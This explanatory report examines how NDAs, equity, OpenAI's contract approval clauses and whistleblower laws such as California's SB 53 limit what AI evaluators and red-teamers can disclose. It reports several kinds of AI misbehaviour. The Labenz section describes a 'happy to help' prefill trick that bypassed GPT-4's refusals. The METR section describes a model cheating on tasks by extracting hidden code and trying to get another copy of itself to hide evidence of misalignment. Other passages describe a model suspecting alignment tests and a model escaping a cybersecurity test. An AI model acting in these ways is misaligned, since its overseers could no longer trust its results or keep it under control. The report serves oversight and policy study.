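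It seems unlikely that workplaces became worse, because deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in an early draft, *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, that safety and other working conditions improved after states limited NDAs. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) report in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* that after state laws weakened NDAs, the affected companies received more press coverage and its tone became more negative.

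The evidence on reports to government is weaker. Sexual harassment complaints to the federal employment agency rose by 26% in the three states, but the data didn't allow a comparison between industries. The estimate for workplace safety complaints was larger, at 43%, but so imprecise that the true effect could have been zero.

### What carries over to AI evaluators

The NDA result probably applies best to an evaluator who wants to criticise a company's conduct. It may understate the effect on her, because she would be easier to identify than an anonymous Glassdoor reviewer. Perhaps six people know the result of a particular virus test, and all of them would be suspected if it leaked.

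Her test results are different, because the three laws freed people to talk only about unlawful conduct, which an adverse finding may not involve, and left confidential technical information protected. The study also treats confidentiality and non-disparagement promises as one broad NDA, so it doesn't separate their effects. It shows that secrecy agreements hold back true and useful complaints, but not how many test results would become public if AI companies dropped any particular clause.

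Equity stakes at AI companies are much larger than those in the studies of ordinary staff. Dyck and colleagues treated employees as having a substantial stake if the average option holding at their company exceeded $6,699. Daniel Kokotajlo's equity in OpenAI was worth about $1.7 million, some 250 times that. No one has measured the effect of sums anywhere near that large. An evaluator who falls out with her employer also has few similar companies to move to, though a reputation for finding real problems could help her get a job at an outside organisation.

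An employee who knows that the accounts are false has to choose between reporting it and keeping quiet. An evaluator can run one more test or give more weight to a reassuring result without believing that she has hidden anything, and counts of whistleblowers would not include such cases. She also has less legal reason to speak up. The wish to avoid liability seems to have played a part in about a third of the fraud cases with a named employee, but an evaluator who reads an ambiguous test cautiously runs little risk of liability.

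In-house accountants are a closer match to AI evaluators, because much of their work is also judgement, such as estimating how long a machine will last. Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues (2022), in *Rank-and-File Accounting Employee Incentives and Financial Reporting Quality*, compared accountants' pay with the quality of their employers' financial reports. The data came from 384 listed American companies between 2000 and 2004, according to Murray (2023), in *Why Do Companies Cook the Books?*. Companies that paid their accountants more produced better reports, but reports were worse where more of the pay depended on profits or the share price. Both patterns were stronger at companies whose senior executives had more to gain from misreporting. This too is a correlation, because better-run companies may choose different pay schemes. I would still give it more weight than the whistleblowing figures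 when judging how equity might affect an evaluator's report.

Many evaluators took their jobs because they worry about AI risk, and they may accept losses that would silence an ordinary employee. A bonus for reporting problems might not suit them. In an experiment on internal reporting, *Whistleblowing on Fraud for Pay* found that when the threat of retaliation was high and the company offered money, people with strong inner motives trusted the organisation less than people who cared more about rewards. Healthcare-style rewards would also be hard to copy, because they are a share of recovered money and an evaluator's adverse finding usually recovers none.

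### Whether equity silences an evaluator or makes her credible

Dyck and colleagues found that share prices fell by about 20% around the day a fraud came to light. An evaluator with $2 million in equity would lose $400,000 from a fall of that size. An adverse finding that delays a release for a month might lower the company's value by 1%, which would cost her $20,000. She therefore has less reason to keep quiet than someone who witnesses a fraud, unless the finding threatens the company's whole business.

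Equity can also give her a reason to speak, since an owner gains when somebody fixes a problem before it grows. In *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson tested how the two pressures combine. They asked 211 participants whether they would report a fraud, varying when their options vested and whether the options were currently worth anything. Among people whose options would vest soon, those with valuable options were more willing to report than those with worthless ones. Among people who had long to wait, those with worthless options were the most willing. The draft was still under revision, and people don't always do what they say they would. About half of the option holders also said they would sell their stock on discovering the fraud. That is illegal, and staff at an unlisted AI company could seldom do it.

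Shareholders have a financial interest in preventing only the harm that the company will pay for. A flaw that exposes customers' data would hurt the share price, so a shareholder wants it fixed. If a model slightly raises the chance of a deadly outbreak, nearly all of the expected harm falls on other people, so her shares give her little reason to object.

Another argument for equity is that colleagues will find it harder to dismiss an evaluator as somebody with nothing to lose. If she asks for a delay, she can point out that it will cost her money as well as them. But this argument works only if equity discourages some warnings. Suppose 20 of 100 possible problems are serious, and evaluators without shares warn about 18 of the serious problems and 24 of the minor ones, while evaluators with shares warn about 12 serious problems and four minor ones.

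| | Evaluators without shares | Evaluators with shares |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 42 | 16 |
| Share of alarms that are serious | 43% | 75% |
| Serious problems that nobody raises | 2 | 8 |

Warnings from evaluators who own shares are more reliable, but those evaluators miss four times as many serious problems as evaluators who own none. If a missed danger does much more harm than a needless delay, the company is better off with evaluators who own no shares.

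Outsiders have less reason to believe a shareholder's warning, because they can't easily tell which statements would benefit the company. Some may take a statement that a model is dangerously capable as advertising. Outsiders have more reason to trust an evaluator with no stake in the company.

An evaluator may sincerely report that she never thinks about her shares at work, but this is weak evidence that they don't affect her, since people don't notice everything that sways their judgement. She may also believe that her friends, her colleagues and her wish to keep a good job influence her more than her shares do, and selling the shares would not remove those pressures. A company could still deal with the financial pressure by paying evaluators entirely in cash and matching the total pay of colleagues who receive equity. If it withheld the equity without replacing it, safety work would mean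 a large pay cut, and some capable people would choose to build models instead.

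## OpenAI's contracts with red-teamers and outside evaluators

Outside testers normally have no shares in the company whose models they test, so the company can't use equity to keep them quiet. It can still control what they publish through their contracts, and it decides whether to invite them back. OpenAI's arrangements are the easiest to study because it has published some of its contract wording and several of its testers have described their work. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the company has used outside red-teamers since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2.

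### The GPT-4 tests of 2022 and 2023

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI hired about 50 academics and other experts to probe the model over six months, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023). OpenAI also gave early access to the model to ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that later became METR.

In 2024 METR published a clarification because some people had mistaken it for an auditor. All its work on GPT-4 and on Anthropic's Claude had been under NDA, and METR had no "right or responsibility" to disclose its findings to anyone outside the companies. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect the decision to release the models. METR couldn't fine-tune GPT-4, meaning train it further on chosen examples, and never had access to the final version. OpenAI had acknowledged both limits in the GPT-4 system card.

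Evaluators have neither a right nor a duty to disclose their findings, and both gaps matter. An evaluator who must report an adverse finding can tell the company that she has no choice. Without that duty, publishing is her own decision, and the company can hold it against her.

Adverse findings about GPT-4 still became public. Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models* recounts that OpenAI's system card showed an early version listing ways to kill the most people with only $1 and explaining how to launder money. After the release, Andrew White, a chemical engineer and red-teamer, told the Financial Times that the model had proposed a possible chemical weapon at his request. Another red-teamer, Aviv Ovadya, argued in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* that red-teaming had to go further. OpenAI may have cleared these interviews in advance,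 but being on the red team didn't rule out public criticism after the release.

### Nathan Labenz and the board member

Nathan Labenz, a GPT-4 tester, lost his place on the red team after he took his concerns outside it. He worked on AI at Waymark, a video company and OpenAI customer. He told the story in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. His written account is *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, republished a longer spoken one.

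Labenz got access to the model as a customer in August 2022, asked whether OpenAI had a safety review, and joined the red team. He had heard that OpenAI paid other testers $100 an hour, but he never asked for money and took none. He tested the model for about 80 hours a week for two months.

The first version Labenz tested did whatever he asked. When he posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, it named people in the field as targets for assassination. OpenAI later supplied a "safety" version and told the testers to expect refusals. That version refused to explain how to kill as many people as possible, but it answered after Labenz typed "happy to help" as the start of its reply. OpenAI's team told him they couldn't reproduce the problem, and he offered screenshots.

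Labenz supported the release of GPT-4, which he considered too weak to cause a catastrophe, but he worried about its successor. He asked whether OpenAI had set conditions the model had to meet before release, and the team wouldn't tell him. He then warned them that he felt obliged to speak to someone more senior, and by his account nobody told him not to.

Labenz consulted a few friends in AI safety, who suggested he speak to a member of OpenAI's board. The board member he met had seen a demonstration of the model but had never used it. Meanwhile, another red-teamer told OpenAI about his conversations. The staff running the project called him to an online meeting, said they had heard he was talking to people outside OpenAI, and removed him from the red team. The board member later wrote to him that they had heard of his "indiscretions" and would handle the matter internally.

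OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly to this account, so Labenz is the only source for its side. He later urged the company to tell its red-teamers more about its plans. He said it replied that it had learned a lot from the first project and would do some things differently.

The reason OpenAI gave Labenz for removing him has some merit, because he had described an unreleased model to outsiders and a company can reasonably forbid that. But OpenAI had also refused to tell him anything that might have reassured him, and it removed him, one of its most active testers, just after he had reached the people responsible for overseeing the company. It could remove him without proving a breach of contract because he was an unpaid volunteer rather than an employee.

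The removal didn't keep Nathan Labenz's main findings from the public. Two weeks after GPT-4's launch, he described them on his own podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, in *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*. Apart from hints, he withheld one finding until November 2023. He had written a prompt that told GPT-4 to pose as a trustworthy contact and trick a target into revealing personal information. Although the prompt stated plainly that the task was criminal, every version of GPT-4 complied until GPT-4 Turbo that November. Labenz had reported this to OpenAI after each update.

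He said he kept silent because he didn't want to teach criminals the method and was afraid of damaging his relationship with OpenAI, which featured Waymark on its website. Testers seldom admit to the second motive. His admission is direct evidence that a business relationship helped delay publication of an adverse finding. No contract clause was involved, however, and his concern about criminals might have been enough by itself to keep him silent.

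Labenz also came to think much better of OpenAI. By late 2023 he was praising its safety work, and he said that as a red-teamer he had seen only a narrow part of it.

### The contract wording OpenAI published in 2025

On 19 November 2025 OpenAI published what it called illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside evaluators. The excerpts seem to come from at least two kinds of contract, because some of the text uses the term "Supplier" for the evaluator and some refers to a "Researcher". The supplier and researcher terms differ on important points, and outsiders can't tell which terms a particular evaluator signed.

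Under the supplier wording, an evaluator may use her results for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial and discloses no confidential information. She must also get OpenAI's written approval before "any publication or disclosure". The published text doesn't limit OpenAI's grounds for refusing, set a deadline for its answer, or require it to give reasons.

The supplier wording defines confidential information broadly, covering anything the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business and technology during the work, the results she produces, and the agreement's terms. It also covers the outputs of unreleased models and anything she discovers by using one. A model counts as unreleased if it isn't publicly available on the date she proposes to publish, so a launch before then can remove the restriction specific to unreleased models.

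But the definition applies separately to each version and snapshot of a model. Evaluators often measure dangerous capabilities on an unreleased version that never refuses a request. Findings from that version therefore remain confidential after the public version launches, even when they describe what the public version could do if someone got past its safeguards.

Under the researcher wording, information stops being confidential two years after it is disclosed, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. In American law, a trade secret is roughly information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The design of a safeguard would probably qualify, but a count of how many novices succeeded at a task is less likely to, particularly once the model is two years old.

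Models improve so quickly that few people would still be using a model two years later, when an evaluator could publish without permission. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. In November 2025 METR compared OpenAI's latest coding model with two trends, one in which time horizons doubled every seven months and another in which they doubled every four. Over two years, time horizons would become about 11 times longer on the slower trend and 64 times longer on the faster one.

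The researcher wording also allows disclosures "required by law or court order", but the evaluator must try to limit what she discloses, seek confidential treatment for it and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. This covers an evaluator who receives a subpoena, but not one who chooses to warn a government agency when no law requires it. By contrast, OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement left departing employees free to give information to any state or federal agency. The published excerpts of the evaluator contracts include no similar promise, though the full contracts may, and whistleblower law may protect some reports regardless.

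### Three findings that test the wording

Suppose the evaluator from the virus study, in which 10 of 12 novices succeeded with the model's help, works under one of these contracts. The table shows three statements she might want to publish.

| Statement | Supplier wording | Researcher wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Ten of 12 novices succeeded with the unreleased model." | She needs written approval | She needs written approval for two years, or longer if the result is a trade secret |
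| "Ten of 12 novices succeeded with the model now on sale." | She needs written approval if the test was part of the contracted work | She needs no approval in a non-commercial research publication |
| "OpenAI would not let us publish." | She probably needs approval | The excerpts leave this unclear |

If an outside evaluator gets her result three weeks before the launch, she can warn OpenAI as forcefully as she likes, but she can't tell a journalist or an evaluator at another organisation. OpenAI may still release the model on schedule because it disagrees with her interpretation or decides that its safeguards are strong enough.

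After the launch, she could buy an ordinary subscription and repeat the study with 24 new volunteers. If the public model helps them as much, she can publish under the researcher wording. METR says it can similarly publish any of its own work that depended only on access the public now has.

But the public model may refuse to discuss the virus. She would then know that the safeguards work against ordinary users, but she couldn't reveal what the model can do without them. The supplier wording also forbids her from using confidential information for anything except the contracted work, so OpenAI could object if she built the second study around a weakness she had found in the first. A colleague who had seen nothing confidential would be safer, because the researcher wording exempts independent work by people without such access.

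Even if she repeated the result on the model on sale, she could publish only that the model helps novices. She could not disclose the most damaging fact, that she had told OpenAI about this danger three weeks before the launch.

An evaluator can avoid these restrictions by signing nothing and testing the model after its release. METR tested two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way in early 2025, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But an evaluator who does this can't warn anyone before the launch and seldom gets to test a version without safeguards.

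The statement about OpenAI's refusal is the hardest to classify. The promise to keep the contract's terms secret may not cover it, because a refusal isn't one of those terms. But she learned of the refusal through the work, and under the supplier wording, nearly all information about OpenAI obtained that way is confidential. A cautious lawyer would probably advise her to say nothing about it.

An outside evaluator can at least point out that OpenAI has a right to approve what she publishes, now that the company has published the clause. But if a system card names her organisation as a tester and no report follows, readers can't tell whether OpenAI refused approval or she ran out of time. A clause that let evaluators announce a refusal would solve this without exposing any technical secret. METR's 2026 agreements for assessments inside AI companies go further and don't require approval to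 publish.

### OpenAI's review of METR's reports

OpenAI redacted parts of METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR wrote in a comment on the website LessWrong that the redactions covered details and specific language from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI on 1 August. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone.

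The checklist was a set of questions to OpenAI about matters that METR couldn't observe. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). The redaction therefore removed some of the evidence for METR's conclusion but not the conclusion itself, so readers had to trust METR's judgement of what they couldn't see.

METR disclosed more about the checklist in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. It summarised OpenAI's assurances, including one that the company had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR considered the summary accurate but had not verified the assurances. It could reveal nothing about the assumptions behind its forecast of how capable OpenAI's models might become within six months, except that OpenAI had shared confidential information.

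The same report notes that OpenAI's communications and legal teams "required review and approval" of the text. METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was to check for confidential information and intellectual property rather than to approve conclusions about risk. METR had made no changes it considered problematic, but it acknowledged that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

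OpenAI describes its own role a little more broadly than METR does, because it also checks factual accuracy. The contract is broader still, since it lists no grounds for refusal. An evaluator who relies on the informal understanding therefore has little legal protection if the people behind it leave or a finding becomes very damaging to OpenAI. Her main protection is that a refusal might become known and hurt OpenAI's reputation, which is another reason it matters whether she may disclose a refusal.

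OpenAI has nevertheless approved embarrassing material. In June 2026, under the same approval requirement, METR (2026) reported detecting a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The cheating made METR's measurement of the model's time horizon nearly useless, because the result was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

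METR also disclosed incidents that it knew about only because OpenAI had shared them. In some of these, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI could have blocked this passage because it depended on non-public information, but it didn't, which is good evidence that the company was using its power narrowly.

Overall, though, METR didn't believe that the model could fully automate AI research, and it was reassured that OpenAI had detected the incidents. The reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also reached reassuring conclusions about the risks they covered. So none of the three reports shows what OpenAI would do if an evaluator concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

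### OpenAI's reasons for requiring approval

OpenAI argues that NDAs allow deeper testing. It gives some evaluators unreleased models, versions with fewer safeguards, and the models' written reasoning, which can show whether a model is deliberately underperforming. METR considers it "very reasonable" for a developer to check a report for accidental leaks.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) write in *Position* that leaked details of a model's design would be valuable to competitors, because design improvements have roughly halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a test loses its value if the developer can train a model on the questions. METR could read GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning only through a connection with no guarantee that OpenAI would not keep the data.

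There is also a good argument for letting developers check evaluators' reports for accuracy. On 12 November 2025, eight days into METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR could hardly have discovered this alone. But a developer needs only a right to comment on a draft to correct such errors, not a right to refuse publication.

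METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days after it learned of the bug. Such a tight schedule may limit what evaluators find more than the approval clause limits what they publish.

OpenAI's rule that payment never depends on the results doesn't limit its control over publication. If OpenAI refuses to approve an evaluator's report, she should still receive her fee, but readers won't see the report. OpenAI required approval of METR's reports even though METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations.

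OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends that reports on outside evaluations describe the version tested, the budget, and the checks for cheating or deliberate underperformance, where security and confidentiality allow. It doesn't recommend that they state whether the developer approved the text, although METR's reports already do this in one sentence.

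The advice does draw attention to an awkward result. Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its deployment, and the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, which makes the correct answers less reassuring.

### Testers without a report of their own

METR and Apollo can publish under their own names and explain the terms they worked under, but most individual experts can't. In 2023, OpenAI set up a Red Teaming Network of experts it may call on. It pays members for each project and lets them publish their other research, but warns that the projects are often subject to NDAs or "remain confidential for an indefinite period". An indefinite period could be much longer than the two years in the researcher wording.

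Members of OpenAI's red teaming network work under NDA, according to AI Singapore's *OpenAI Red Teaming Network* (2024), a copy of the network's FAQ. Their findings usually become public through OpenAI, which has published many of them in system cards and blog posts. OpenAI also chooses which members to contact for each project. A member it stopped contacting after a harsh assessment would have no way to know whether the assessment was the reason.

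Sherwood News interviewed four people who had tested OpenAI's models, and two of them asked to remain anonymous because of their NDAs. Most of the testers thought that OpenAI took safety seriously and had acted on their feedback. The NDAs made these two reluctant to be named even in a fairly favourable account, so such agreements probably discourage criticism at least as much.

Experts who fill in surveys have even less control over what the public learns. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a version that didn't refuse requests. The specialists then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI included the exercise in both system cards.

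A summary of expert scores can hide an important disagreement. Suppose ten experts rate a model's help with work on a virus from 0 to 10, and eight give it 2 while two give it 9. The average is 3.4, so a system card could truthfully describe the help as limited on average. But the two high scores might come from the only experts who had worked with that virus. If their contracts made the scores confidential, they couldn't publish a dissent.

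OpenAI handled criticism more openly when it released gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone can download and modify. It asked outside assessors to review its method for estimating the worst harm someone could do by retraining the models. It then reported which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. OpenAI still wrote the account, but readers could see where the reviewers had disagreed with it. The company could make its expert surveys similarly open by publishing every score without the experts' names.

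Small testing companies fall between individual experts and organisations such as METR. They could publish under their own names, but they also have customers to keep. Leonard Tang, the chief executive of Haize Labs, helped to found the company because he thought someone without a conflict of interest should test the leading developers' models. OpenAI paid Haize Labs for red-teaming GPT-4o, and Tang told Sherwood News that Anthropic was a customer too.

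Much less is public about the contracts of individual red-teamers who work for other developers or through staffing firms. A red-teamer hired through a staffing firm may have to follow both the firm's confidentiality terms and the developer's, and may have no direct contact with the people who write the system card. It is unknown whether staffing-firm contracts restrict red-teamers more than OpenAI's contracts with its own red-teamers do.

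## California's whistleblower law and the contractors it leaves out

An outside evaluator whose contract forbids her to publish could still take her finding to a government if the company were barred from punishing her for it. In September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a California law that protects some employees of AI developers who report serious dangers. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records that it was added to the state's statutes on 29 September, and its protections took effect in January 2026. Early drafts also protected contractors, but the final version doesn't.

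### Who may report what, and to whom

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, although Anthropic had told legislators that the law would apply to companies like it.

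California's general whistleblower law already protected employees who reported what they reasonably believed was a violation of law. SB 53 gave AI developers new duties, so any employee may now report a breach of them. It also lets a smaller group, "covered employees", report dangers even when no law has been broken. These are employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

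The law lets a covered employee report a danger before anyone suffers harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, explains that she needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, concluded that the law mostly protects reports made after someone has been hurt. Most of the law's "critical safety incidents" are indeed harms that have already happened, such as an injury caused by a model that escaped its developer's control, but the newsroom's conclusion seems mistaken because the list of incidents determines which employees are covered, not what they may report.

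A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
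- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

These conditions exclude some findings that evaluators would consider serious. If a model helped criminals carry out ten separate poisonings with 20 victims each, no single incident would pass the threshold. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a cyberattack directed by a human falls outside the definition, however large. An evaluator who finds a model greatly helps human hackers therefore has less protection than a colleague who finds it helps people make weapons.

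A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, notes that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The list does not include journalists, the public or outside evaluators.

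Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee who reported every month and tell its officers and directors about reports every quarter, except any who are accused in the report. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that employers must send staff a written notice of their rights each year and have them acknowledge it.

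The channel offers little anonymity when only a few people know a test result, and the law doesn't expressly forbid a company to look for the source. An employee may use the channel if she acts in good faith, but she is protected against retaliation only if she has reasonable cause. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if her manager identified her and dismissed her.

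### How the drafts lost their contractors

SB 53 was state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier AI. Newsom had vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024. According to the San Francisco Public Press, SB 1047 would have protected contractors, advisers and board members, and the expert panel that Newsom appointed after the veto also favoured covering contractors and third parties. Early drafts of SB 53 covered both groups.

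Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 replaced that wording with the narrower definition of a covered employee. The Assembly committee's analysis, dated 11 September, lists the removal of contractors among the changes made to address opposition concerns, and notes that this left outside red-teamers and auditors without protection. By then the bill had also lost its requirement for independent audits from 2030, which would have guaranteed outside evaluators a role.

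Nobody has publicly said who asked for contractors to be removed from the bill. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he couldn't recall the details of the late changes, and his office declined to name the people involved. His staff acknowledged that he had talked to TechNet, a trade group, and that Anthropic had given technical assistance before it publicly supported the bill. Neither fact shows that TechNet or Anthropic requested the removal.

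Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower coverage. He argued that protecting more people could lead to more unfair use of the law against companies, and that developers had reason to worry about their trade secrets. His first concern has some weight because contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. The Institute for Law & AI also sees an advantage in limiting protection to people responsible for safety, because they are well placed to judge risks and should make better-informed reports.

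Trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce objected to special whistleblower rules for one industry. They preferred existing law, which sets a clear standard by protecting reports of illegal acts. They argued that researchers often disagree about what is risky and that "substantial danger" is a subjective test. Their objection to protecting reports of lawful dangers applies equally to employees and contractors.

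Some early supporters of the bill criticized its narrowing. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, said the change threatened transparency in an industry with little regulation. The San Francisco Public Press found that federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways all protect contractors.

The critics have the better case on contractors who do safety work. Legislators could have limited how many contractors the law covers by protecting only those responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, as they did with employees. The worry about trade secrets is also weaker than it seems, because SB 53 protects reports to officials and managers, not the public, and exempts reports to the Attorney General from California's public records law. Telling the Attorney General about a dangerous result doesn't pass secrets to a competitor, even though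 a red-teamer who works for several developers carries more secrets between companies than an employee does.

### The law applied to four workers

In the invented virus study, 10 of 12 novices succeeded with the model and 3 of 12 without it, yet the draft system card claims the model gave no meaningful help.

The salaried evaluator who ran the study is almost certainly a covered employee, because assessing this risk is her job. If her result meets the definition of a catastrophic risk, she can report it to her manager or the Attorney General, and the company may not dismiss her for it or use an NDA to stop her. But company lawyers could argue that the released model creates no foreseeable risk of 50 deaths, because the virus was harmless and she tested a version of the model that never refuses. They could also argue that SB 53 excludes information already available from public sources, and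 that three novices succeeded with a search engine. She doesn't need proof, only reasonable cause, which seven extra successes among 12 people would help to establish. SB 53 would not protect her if she published the result or gave it to a journalist.

She would have a stronger legal position once the system card was released, though by then the public could already use the model. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires a large developer to summarise the results of the risk assessments it carried out under its own safety framework. If the published card kept the reassuring claim or omitted a study that the framework called for, she could report a violation of law. The company would have a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which leaves room for disagreement about what a study with 24 volunteers can prove.

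An engineer who maintains the company's billing system might read about the virus result in an internal chat. He isn't a covered employee, and a dangerous test result breaks no law, so he may have nothing he can safely report before the release. After the release, he can report a misleading system card to a government agency or his manager, because the general law covers every employee who reports a violation.

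Other engineers are harder to classify. Someone who prevents the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is arguably addressing the risk of a critical safety incident. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a broad reading of the law could include everyone in information security, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team. A court may have to decide, but it probably couldn't do so until someone had lost a job. Luskin points to another possible remedy, the existing right of California employees to sue over a dismissal that violates public policy.

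The red-team contractor who ran the same study on a six-week contract has no protection as a contractor under SB 53 or the general law. The company could decline to hire him again because he went to the Attorney General. SB 53 bans agreements that prevent reporting, but only for covered employees, so he can't rely on it to escape his NDA. He could try to persuade a court that he was really an employee. The Institute for Law & AI considers this arguable for someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract, but it would be difficult with a six-week contract.

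He could also send a report to California's Office of Emergency Services, which accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public. That wouldn't protect him from retaliation, and it suits evaluators badly. The virus result isn't an incident, because nobody has been harmed. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring wouldn't count either if it did so in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The office must review incident reports from developers but may ignore those from the public.

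An outside evaluation organisation cannot legally dismiss an employee for reporting a violation if California law governs her employment. This probably covers violations by the developer, since the general law doesn't specify who must have committed the violation. The more realistic danger is that the developer will refuse her organisation early access to its next model. SB 53 doesn't prevent this, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that evaluation providers have no protection even when they help a government investigation.

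### What retaliation would cost the company

California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much in less than 11 minutes. Other violations of SB 53, such as failing to report an incident, carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

The right to sue is a stronger deterrent. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't automatically suspend that order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

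It is less clear how much money she would receive. The Institute for Law & AI expects a successful whistleblower to be entitled to damages, but Luskin objects that SB 53 itself doesn't specify compensatory damages or back pay. The San Francisco Public Press adds that the law doesn't mention lost equity. For an evaluator with $2 million in shares, that omission could matter more than any dispute over salary.

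SB 53 also allows employers to require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute, usually without a public hearing. An evaluator could therefore win her case without her colleagues learning that the law had protected her.

### The federal bill and its broader definition

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, in May 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, restrictive exit agreements and NDAs at AI companies prompted the bill, and 22 groups wrote in support of it.

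The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill expressly covers reports to members of Congress. It doesn't restrict protection to safety staff or require that a danger threaten a minimum number of deaths.

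*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that escaped from a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An employee who foresaw the escape would have had difficulty using SB 53 unless she also had reason to expect mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Under the federal bill, she would only need reason to believe that OpenAI was failing to deal with a substantial and specific danger.

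A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the Secretary hadn't decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. An evaluator earning $300,000 a year who was out of work for 18 months would receive $900,000 plus interest. No contract or company policy could waive these rights, and a company couldn't force her into arbitration first. A clause requiring approval for any disclosure, like the supplier wording in OpenAI's contracts, therefore couldn't remove her protection for reporting to a regulator.

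The bill would still leave out some outside evaluators, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker "any compensation". As written, it seems to give evaluators who take the company's money more protection than those who refuse it. Nathan Labenz tested GPT-4 without pay, and METR takes no fees from developers and pays its own staff. A court would have to decide whether free access to a model counts as compensation.

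Congress had not passed the bill by August 2026. PolicySoup's legislative tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, shows no progress beyond the bill's referral to a Senate committee. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues, who reported the amendment, considered it the proposal's best chance of a vote.

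Another draft, the U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), contains a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. It would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on the final wording, it could add federal protections and replace some of California's.

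### Contractors under European Union law

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects a broader range of people. It covers those who learn of a breach through their work, including self-employed contractors, volunteers, former workers and people who work for a company's subcontractors and suppliers. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to cover breaches of the Act, starting on 2 August 2026. The European Commission opened an anonymous channel for such reports in November 2025.

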